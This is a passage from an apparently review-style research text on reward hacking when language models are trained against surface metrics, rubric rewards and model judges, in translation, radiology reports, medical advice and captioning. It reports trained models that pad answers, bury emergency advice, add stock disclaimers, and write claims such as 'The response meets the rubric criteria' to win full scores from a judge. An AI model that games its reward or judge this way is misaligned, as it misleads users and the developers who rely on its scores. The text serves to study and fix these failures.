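Liu and colleagues also observed a failure that is harder to notice. In one example, the source sentence says that two sports organisations share the goal of making gymnastics and other sports as safe as possible. A fluent Chinese translation adds that athletes can then concentrate on training and competing without worrying about safety. MetricX scored it −2.05, better than the example's Korean translation (−2.36), its repeated translation (−2.91) and its English paraphrase (−3.08). A Chinese reader without the source wouldn't notice that the claim was added. The example doesn't include the same translation without the addition, so it shows that a translation with an added claim can still score well, but not that the claim raised the score.

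To repair the reward, Liu and colleagues added two checks. The first gives the lowest possible score to any translation in the wrong language. The second pairs words in the source with words in the translation that have similar embeddings. If the source has m words, the translation n, and the program finds a pairs, the alignment score is

$$r_{\text{wa}}=\frac{2a}{m+n}$$

which falls when the translation leaves words out or adds new ones. They multiply this score by 20 and add it to MetricX's. The table shows the effect of each check on LLaMAX3. The last two columns are for translation out of seven test languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, and xCOMET is a learned metric that the researchers modified to give wrong-language output its lowest score.

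| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

With the language check alone, xCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by three. A developer who watched only learned metrics would have seen an improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in spBLEU to added content. Translation lengths only partly support this explanation, because the starting model's translations were even longer, so training may have kept additions rather than introduced them.

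Word alignment brought the model's translations close to the length of human translations and raised spBLEU above its starting value. In separate tests on validation data, increasing the weight of word alignment from 0 to 20 worsened the MetricX score from −4.38 to −5.27 but raised spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7. Human judges also preferred the model trained with word alignment to the starting model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they chose its translations in 42% of cases and called 34% ties. From English to Kannada, they chose its translations in 51% of cases and called 39% ties.

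The alignment score still counts words without checking claims. If a 20-word translation matches a 20-word source perfectly, adding a "not" that has no counterpart in the source lowers the total reward by 0.49. Any other unmatched word carries the same penalty, and the MetricX scores of the four flawed outputs in the example differed by more than that. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" might carry no penalty, since embeddings of opposites are often close enough for the program to pair them.

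### Wrong numbers chosen by COMET

The clearest quiet changes come from an experiment that involved no training on the metric. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose among a model's translations. For each source sentence x, a translation model between English and German wrote 100 samples. The program then compared every sample with the others and selected the one with the highest average score:

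$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

Here C is the set of samples and u is the metric, which treats each of the other samples in turn as the reference.

In one German source sentence, a musician left his band in 1970, but COMET selected a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another case, it selected a translation that misspelled the Algerian president's name. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such errors where most of the other samples had the correct number or name.

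The researchers then checked numbers across about 2,000 sentences and inspected the mismatches by hand to exclude legitimate differences such as "15" and "fifteen". When they used BLEU to choose translations, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. The rate was 7.2% with an older version of COMET and 16.6% with a newer one trained on more detailed human error ratings. In translations into German, the two versions of COMET also scored lower on matching people's names, at 54 and 53, compared with 62 for BLEU and 70 for ordinary decoding, which looks for a highly probable translation.

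Retraining COMET on artificial examples helped only partly. The score for matching numbers in translation into English rose from 90.3 to 92.7 out of 100, but ordinary decoding reached 95.9. Some of the errors may have come from using other samples as references, since COMET was built to compare translations with human ones. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead selected the samples closest to two human translations, the gaps narrowed, but COMET still did worse than the overlap metrics.

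These changes of meaning are easy to miss. The selection resembles part of a GRPO step, since the 1980 translation would get a positive advantage in a GRPO group scored the same way. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation pressure can favour an altered fact. But a model wouldn't necessarily learn a habit of altering facts, because the error that scores well may differ from sentence to sentence, as it did with the edits that BERTScore scored too highly.

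Some of Yan and colleagues' other results might hide similar errors. In English-to-German translation, optimising for COMET raised its score by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%. Optimising for UniTE, another learned metric, raised its score by 19% and lowered BLEU by 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models moved towards translations with similar meaning but different words. That is plausible, since optimising for either metric also raised the other's score. But both metrics build on the same pre-trained network and might miss the same errors, so their agreement can't rule out altered numbers or names.

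### When BLEU worked as a reward

In *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an assistant trained on BLEU gave better answers, which suggests that rewarding shared words does not generally lead models to distort meaning. *BLEUBERI* first tested how often BLEU matched people's choices about which of two chatbot answers was better. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU matched them in 74.2% of cases, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1% for choosing the longer answer.

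They then trained three models with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they took the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives average results on four instruction-following tests, judged by another language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
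| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model for the largest Qwen model, and slightly better for Llama. Random rewards gave almost no gain, so GRPO alone doesn't explain the improvement. Two annotators, both co-authors who hadn't helped set up the comparison, read 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

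The results on factual accuracy are the most relevant to changes of meaning. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with VeriScore, which checks the individual claims in a long answer. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained on BLEU scored higher than the version trained with a reward model on two of three question sets and about the same on the third. If the BLEU-trained model had learned to add "not" often, it would have made many true claims false and lowered its score. VeriScore might still miss an occasional reversal, and it doesn't measure whether the answer responds to the question.

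Chang and colleagues credit their success to better base models, references and training algorithms than earlier projects. The base model matters because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model itself writes. Qwen's answers were mostly coherent from the start, while Llama first needed imitation training to handle chat prompts.

BLEU compares an answer with a reference text, so its accuracy depends on the quality of that reference. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU scores matched human preferences in over 72% of cases. With one from a model with half a billion parameters, they matched in 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer.

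The remaining reason is that, in ordinary answers, the right words usually accompany the right facts. Asked for the world's population in 2000, one chatbot gave 6.1 billion and another gave 6.955 billion. The reference answer contained 6.1 billion, so the correct response matched more of its word sequences and got a BLEU score of 0.18 instead of 0.10. Many factual errors involve a name, date or figure, and these lower the BLEU score when the reference contains the correct one. BLEU can therefore improve accuracy overall even if it doesn't detect a stray "not". The link between wording and correctness is weaker in mathematics, where equivalent solutions can look very different, and BLEU agreed poorly with human judgments there.

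One side effect of training on BLEU supports the idea that a phrase can spread without improving the score. After training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the larger one 27.1%. Both models rarely used the word before, and it appeared in under 1% of the references, so it was unlikely to raise an answer's BLEU score. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from the models' earlier training. "Certainly!" is harmless, but the same process could spread a stock hedge that neither raises the reward nor noticeably lowers it.

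Embedding similarity has had some success as well. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam. They rewarded explanations for being close to a tutor's explanation, using

$$R_{\text{sim}}=4\,\big(\cos(v_{\text{gen}},v_{\text{tutor}})-\cos(v_{\text{gen}},v_{\text{avg}})\big)$$

where v_gen is the embedding of the model's explanation, v_tutor that of the tutor's, and v_avg an average over explanations in the dataset. Subtracting the second cosine removes credit for sounding like a typical explanation. It probably does little to separate "safe" from "not safe", since both versions should be about equally close to the average.

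Three language models compared the explanations in pairs. Their ratings imply that they would prefer the embedding-trained model's explanation to a ROUGE-trained model's about 57% of the time. But the reward also gave a full point for the correct multiple-choice answer, which limited how much reward the model could gain while getting the facts wrong. Accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was almost the same with either reward, at about 58%. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still find ways to game the embedding score.

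### Chest X-ray reports

Radiology is a harder test because a single word can reverse a finding. "No pneumothorax" means the radiologist saw no air between the lung and the chest wall, while a pneumothorax may need urgent treatment. If a model copies a 30-word report but leaves out one "no", its ROUGE-L score falls by only 0.017.

Researchers usually measure clinical accuracy with programs like CheXpert and CheXbert, which check a report for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. An F1 score then compares the findings in the model's report with those in the radiologist's. RadGraph instead extracts medical terms and the relations between them, and compares those.

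*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards on the same model, RadVLM. The model has eight billion parameters and had learned from a dataset of over a million image and text pairs before GRPO. One reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU, and another was RadCliQ, which combines wording scores with clinical ones. In the table, the first CheXbert column pools all findings, and the second gives rare findings the same weight as common ones.

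| Reward | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, equal weight | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 207 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 171 |
| RadGraph | 22.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 93 |

Training with BERTScore or GLEU as the reward improved clinical accuracy almost as much as training with RadCliQ, and slightly more when rare findings counted as much as common ones. The more clinical-sounding RadGraph reward cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered every score except RadGraph's own. Gundersen and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of reward hacking. A developer who checked the average length would see the change immediately, but a doctor reading one short report might not realise that a finding was missing.

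The gains from BERTScore and GLEU seem surprising, because neither score should change much when a report omits "no". A likely explanation is that reports of a real pneumothorax also describe its size and side, and perhaps a chest tube. A model can't match those words reliably unless it recognises the pneumothorax in the image, so a reward for matching the wording indirectly rewards recognising the finding.

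*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) measured how often a text-similarity reward and a clinical reward push a model in the same direction. It had a seven-billion-parameter model write four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays, then calculated each report's advantage twice, from BLEU-4 (ordinary BLEU) and from CheXpert F1. The two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of the reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards. BLEU-4 therefore usually pushed the model in the clinically right direction, but before reinforcement learning it pushed the wrong way for up to a quarter of the reports.

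Guo and colleagues raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506 by training on BLEU-4, a reward they chose after trying clinical ones. With CheXpert F1 as the reward, training collapsed early in every attempt, which they attribute to large differences in reward within each group. Training on RadGraph raised CheXpert F1 only to 0.480. They also show how piling up medical terms could game RadGraph. A string that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.75, while a readable report with the same findings scores 0.50. They present the string as an illustration and don't attribute it to a trained model. If a model did write such reports, it would be obvious that the text was broken.

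Both studies found that word-overlap rewards can improve clinical accuracy, but the RadGraph reward did much more damage in Gundersen and colleagues' experiment than in Guo and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues penalise drift from the starting model roughly ten times as strongly and return the model to its best checkpoint every few passes through the data.

When Guo and colleagues removed the drift penalty, reinforcement learning still raised BLEU-4 from 0.118 to 0.132, but CheXpert F1 fell from 0.474 to 0.463. Most of that fall came from recall, the share of the radiologist's positive findings that the model also reports, which dropped from 0.431 to 0.416. The wording moved closer to the radiologists' while the model missed slightly more findings. We would expect this pattern from the argument, and the missing findings would be quiet changes. But the evidence is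 weak, because the drop in F1 is small and the RadGraph score rose from 0.220 to 0.235.

*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers started with a clinical reward, CheXbert F1, and tested the effect of adding BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs.

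| Reward | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised training) | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| CheXbert F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| CheXbert F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| CheXbert F1 first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

In Lu and colleagues' table, the clinical reward raised F1 by a third while halving BLEU-4, so clinical accuracy can improve while similarity to the reference wording falls. The figures give little support to their stronger conclusion that mixing this reward with BLEU-2 from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style. The loss is 0.004, and adding BLEU-2 later produced a gain of 0.002, so both differences could be chance.

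The studies also make different comparisons. Gundersen's and Guo's teams tested whether a wording reward improves on supervised training and found that it does. Lu and colleagues tested whether a wording reward adds anything to a reward that already measures findings, and it seems mainly to improve the wording.

The results for the clinical reward are harder to reconcile, because it worked for Lu and colleagues but collapsed for Guo and colleagues. Lu and colleagues used a smaller model, a different labelling program and eight reports per X-ray instead of four, any of which might explain the difference. The teams also report different problems with the reward. Guo and colleagues found that it varied too much within groups, while in Lu and colleagues' full dataset, 35.5% of groups had the same reward for every report, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

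Lu and colleagues' clinical reward also raised recall more, from 0.386 to 0.617, while Guo and colleagues' BLEU-4 reward raised it from 0.431 to 0.455. When the image is unclear, a wording score rewards the likelier sentence, which for most findings is one reporting that the finding is absent. The difference in recall fits this explanation, though the models and scoring methods are too different for a firm comparison.

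All these clinical scores also miss some changes in meaning. When Guo and colleagues compute CheXpert F1, they count a finding as absent if the report denies it, calls it uncertain or doesn't mention it. The score would therefore change if a model turned "pneumothorax" into "no pneumothorax", but not if it turned "no pneumothorax" into "possible pneumothorax". Physicians' ratings of Adewuyi and colleagues' model suggest that gains on automatic scores may also mean little to doctors.

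### No known case of learned negation

No policy in these studies learned to negate or reverse its reference while keeping a high similarity score. The closest case is Ziegenbein and colleagues' argument-rewriting model, which sometimes reversed a writer's stance, but its reward had no similarity term. COMET selected translations that contained altered facts, but the model that produced them wasn't trained on COMET. Liu and colleagues did train translation models on a learned metric, and the models' less obvious failure was adding content.

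The absence of reported reversals is stronger evidence where the researchers' tests could have detected them. BLEUBERI's fact-checking and the X-ray labelling programs should have exposed a model that often reversed claims, and both mostly showed improvement. This is good evidence that word-overlap rewards do not generally teach models to reverse meaning. But it applies only to capable models with good references and no second objective that favours a reversal. According to the argument, pressure to reverse meaning should be weakest under these conditions.

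The evidence is much less informative about rare reversals and added hedges. Aggregate scores can rise even if a model makes a few new errors, and the X-ray labels treat an uncertain finding as an absent one. In a more direct test, people would count contradictions and changes in certainty in outputs from before and after training that are equally similar to their references. If training teaches a model to exploit the score's insensitivity to meaning, the counts should be higher after training.

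## Hedges, disclaimers and caveats that earn reward

Adding a "not" or "possibly" slightly lowers an overlap score, so a model usually gains from the addition only if training also favours something else. Some rewards, however, give points for the added words themselves. If a reward checks whether a medical answer advises seeing a doctor, adding that advice raises the score, regardless of its effect on the rest of the answer. Such checks are common in rubric rewards, where a second language model, the judge, marks each answer against a list of criteria.

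### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric's criteria often differ from prompt to prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that rubrics are written in natural language, so any ambiguity in them affects the scores.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common form of the reward. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge returns gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

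$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a six-week-old baby. The rubric gives 5 points for stating that the baby needs urgent medical care, 2 for naming warning signs, 2 for advising the parent to consult a professional, and 1 for clear language. An answer that does all four gets a reward of 1. All four are presence criteria, which test whether the answer contains something. The table shows how an answer can state that the baby needs urgent care and still undo that statement.

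| What the answer adds | Effect on "the baby needs urgent care" |
|---|---|
| "This doesn't apply to babies who are feeding normally." | Withdraws it for many readers |
| Fifteen paragraphs on clothing and room temperature, placed before it | Makes it easy to miss |
| "Most babies with a fever can safely wait a day or two." | Contradicts it |

A judge that looks only for the statement gives all three answers full marks. A careful judge might decide that a self-contradictory answer doesn't state the claim, but none of the four criteria requires checking for contradictions. Adding a criterion worth 1 point for consistent advice would lower the third answer's reward only to 10/11, or 0.91.

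### What a medical model learned from presence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of the reward in existing rubrics depends on whether something is present in the answer. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that check for presence carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether the answer is correct or avoids some fault carried 8.6%.

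They then compared the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO training on such rubrics. The judge during training was GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two they used. The last two columns show how often the answers met each kind of criterion, weighted by points.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
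| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a given style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a given fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores for safety disclaimers rose the most, by 34.9 points. These criteria have 8.4% of the weight but contributed 2.9 of the 13.5 points of total gain, or about a fifth. A typical one requires the answer to tell users to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, and one stock sentence satisfies it in almost any answer. Taken literally, that sentence also makes the answer's other advice conditional on seeing a provider first, which would be harmful in an emergency.

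Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric, so they weren't counting disclaimers. Although the answers contained more disclaimers, their average safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

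The same three models, all strong judges, preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts without the rubric, but preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% with it. Replacing the training judge with a perfect one would therefore not have solved the problem.

Some of this reversal comes from the instructions for judging without a rubric, which penalise padding and rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The trained model's answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, so they were bound to lose on conciseness. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly differed (a correlation of −0.01). This suggests that the trained model made more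 false claims largely because its answers contained more claims overall.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 45% to 56%, the safety rating barely moved, and the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their analysis is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. Their results show that training on presence criteria increases disclaimers, but they don't show how often those disclaimers change what an answer means, because the study didn't count disclaimers that contradict the advice around them.

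### Judges that give credit too easily

In a second set of runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, to see what happens when the judge misapplies the rubric. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share, by weight, all three stronger judges rejected. Over training, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical prompts and from 63% to 75% for science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The share also rose for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge.

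They classified 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria. In 32.9%, the judge had accepted a text that met only one part of a requirement with several parts, and in 21.1% it had accepted a text that was on topic but didn't make the required claim. In another 16.6%, the text made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A judge that makes this last mistake would credit "safe for children" when the criterion demands "safe for children over two", so the model would lose no reward by leaving out the age limit.

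The training score, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, kept rising while the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score.

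### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also earn credit by saying that it has done what the criteria require. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for training on science rubrics. In one, the model imitated answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

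One prompt asked the models to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model that had started by imitating answers wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it the full score of 1.000. The other model wrote out explicit formulas and got 0.648.

After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers under new instructions, which ruled out credit for claims of compliance alone and required the judge to quote supporting text. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing or only a heading. The first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The new instructions caused nearly all of the first model's fall,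 since its average was already 0.422 before the program checked the quotations. So the judge could notice most of the missing content when told to look for it.

In another run, the larger model's instructions didn't mention maximising the score, and the trained model began writing outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced instructions to "Provide a quantitative example" and discuss the performance implications. The judge scored this response 30 out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

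Wang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up claims of compliance from the answers it imitated and that reinforcement learning amplified them. This would fit the earlier finding that "Certainly!" spread during training on BLEU, except that here the phrases also raised the reward. These answers are a clear case of trained models satisfying a check for content with words about the content, although they don't reverse a claim. Any reader who wanted the derivation would notice that it was missing.

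### Clinical answers that score higher and are worse

Readers may not notice when an answer contains the right advice but fails to make it clear. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical models in which this flaw became common. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

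Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer to an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The answer still advises calling 911, so checking only what it asserts would reveal no error, but the delay changes its effect on a reader who needs to act quickly. To the message "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

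To trace the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a risky test without good reason | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

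Deleting the most important advice changed the reward about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. If the effects add up, a model that deletes the advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points. Here the reward does little to discourage a serious omission and gives the model a reason to fill the space with something else.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave important faults out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the adding up of points. Under a sum, a model can make up for a missed emergency referral with easy points elsewhere. The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives a group's points only if every criterion in it holds. With qᵢ = 1 when the answer complies with criterion i, the score of group k is

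$$\tilde s_k=\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i$$

where Iₖ is the set of criteria in the group. If the baby's need for urgent care and the warning signs are in one group, an answer that omits the first gets nothing for the second.

Grouping the criteria without changing a word raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a short description, with a condition that voids the group's points, raised it to 36.8. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The experiments also support the explanation that criteria were missing. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, that the answer must address the question and stay within its scope, raised appropriateness to 34.2. The comparison favors this criterion because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Combining the rewritten groups with the new criterion raised appropriateness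 to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

All these scores come from a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agreement with physicians (0.62) was slightly below the physicians' agreement with each other (0.65). Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a stable preference. For creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in general. The damage was greatest in medicine, where naming things earned the most reward and one decision often matters more than everything else.

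### A penalty for hedging

In these examples the model earned points by adding statements. A model can also use hedges to avoid losing points, because a vague claim is rarely false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this in a reward for detailed image captions. A judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each against the image. In one version of the reward, a caption starts at 1 and loses points for its errors. If the judge lists ten differences, each major error lowers the score by 0.1.

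If an awning is plainly red, "a red or orange awning" avoids the risk of naming the wrong colour but tells the reader less. The judge's instructions therefore count a hedge as an error when the image clearly settles the matter, and accept it when the image is ambiguous. A separate penalty then multiplies the reward R:

$$R\leftarrow R\cdot e^{-c\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})},\qquad n_{\text{free}}=\left\lfloor\frac{\text{words in the caption}}{90}\right\rfloor$$

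Here n_amb is the number of hedging phrases that a program finds, and c is 0.1. The program's list includes "possibly", "appears", "around", "hard to tell" and alternatives such as "X or Y". A 200-word caption can contain two of these without a penalty, and each additional one lowers the reward by about 10%.

By itself, the penalty is too weak to remove the incentive to hedge, so most of the deterrent depends on the judge. Suppose a 200-word caption would make three major errors among ten differences, for a reward of 0.7. If the model replaces the three wrong claims with hedges and the judge accepts them, one hedge exceeds the allowance and the reward rises to 0.905. It would take four excess hedges to bring the reward below 0.7. But if the judge follows its instructions and counts all three hedges as major errors, the reward is 0.7 × 0.905, or 0.63, which is less than the caption would have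 earned with the original errors.

The phrase count also doesn't take the image into account. A caption of a blurred photograph can exceed its allowance even when every hedge is justified. A hedge such as "the photograph leaves the animal's species open" isn't penalized, because it contains no listed phrase. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may learn hedges that the program doesn't detect.

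*ClaimDiff-RL* calls hedging a common form of reward hacking and includes a penalty to guard against it. The penalty doesn't show how often a model would learn to hedge for reward without it. Measuring that would require training the model without either the penalty or the judge's rule on hedges, and counting its hedges on unambiguous images before and after training. The reward also differs from a surface-form reward because the judge checks claims against the image, so hedging may be a risk even when a reward tests what a text asserts.

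### Judges that mark down uncertainty

Judge models sometimes penalise hedges. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built EMBER, a test set that measures how judge models react to epistemic markers, the phrases that show how sure a writer is. Adding "I'm certain that" or "I'm not sure, but" to an answer doesn't change whether it is correct, so a judge of correctness should give the same verdict. The markers affected all the judges they tested, including GPT-4o. The judges tended to mark down answers with either kind of marker, and they penalised uncertainty more than strong assertion.

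A model trained on such a judge could lose reward for honestly saying that its evidence is weak, even when its answer is correct. The same answer without that caveat may score higher. These results are for judges from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Together with the results on rubrics, this bias suggests that the highest-scoring answer would state its main claim firmly and add a general warning at the end. A hedge attached to the claim may lower the judge's rating of it, while a disclaimer elsewhere earns points from a separate criterion. This prediction combines two separate findings and would need a test on a single trained model. If it is right, training would move caveats away from the claims they limit, to where a hurried reader is least likely to see them.

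### Summaries that lose their qualifications

When models summarise research, the better-documented error is leaving caveats out. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the researchers had, even when prompted for accuracy. For example, they turned findings about one study's participants into general claims. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries.

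The odds of containing broad generalisations were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the human summaries contained such generalisations, their odds would be 0.25, and an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 55% for the models' summaries.

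Nobody has shown that a surface-form reward caused the models to drop qualifications. Models may drop them because summaries have little room for them and because the training texts include news reports that do the same. Judges that penalize uncertainty, or that credit a claim without its required qualifier, could have the same effect, but the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training. It does show that a developer who checks only for added hedges will miss dropped qualifications, a common way that models change a claim's certainty.

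### Telling a warranted hedge from one that buys score

Because a warranted hedge depends on the evidence, a developer can test for that dependence. The developer needs two sets of questions, one where the evidence is strong and one where it is weak, and should measure

$$D=P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{weak evidence})-P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{strong evidence})$$

before and after training. Suppose a model hedges on 40% of the weakly supported claims and 10% of the well-supported ones, so that D is 30 percentage points. If both rates are 80% after training, D is zero. The model hedges more, but its hedges no longer tell the reader anything about the evidence. If the rates are instead 80% and 10%, D has risen to 70 points and the training has improved the answers.

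The same comparison works for disclaimers if the questions differ in urgency rather than evidence. Advice to see a doctor should appear much more often in answers about chest pain than in answers about storing a thermometer.

A developer can test whether a particular hedge earns reward by deleting it and scoring the answer again. Someone who knows the evidence but not the scores should then judge whether the shorter answer overstates the claim. If it does, the hedge was warranted, even if it also raised the score. If the deletion lowers the score but leaves the answer just as accurate and useful, the hedge served only to raise the score.

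Deleting hedges shows what the reward favours, but not why the model wrote them. To find out why, a developer can train a second copy of the model on the same prompts without the criterion that rewards hedging. If unwarranted hedges appear only in the copy trained with the criterion, and this holds across several training runs, the criterion is the likely cause.

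## Checks that read meaning, and what they miss

Developers can also fix the reward before training, so that a change of meaning lowers the score. Some retrain an existing metric or encoder on examples of the changes it misses. Others add a model that compares the claims in two texts, or have a language model judge each answer.

### Retraining a score on negated sentences

Anschütz and colleagues retrained BLEURT and MPNet on 68,780 sentence pairs, half with opposite meanings (labelled 0) and half with the same meaning (labelled 1). Most of the opposite pairs came from a collection of Wikipedia claims and their refutations, and a program that adds or removes "not" produced others. For the equivalent pairs, a paraphrasing model wrote a faithful version of each sentence. The researchers also added about 9,000 translations with human ratings so that the metrics would still react to other errors.

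The repaired versions are NegBLEURT, a learned metric, and NegMPNet, an encoder. The table compares their sensitivity with that of the unrepaired scores. As before, a value of 1 means an error lowers the score as much as an empty output would.

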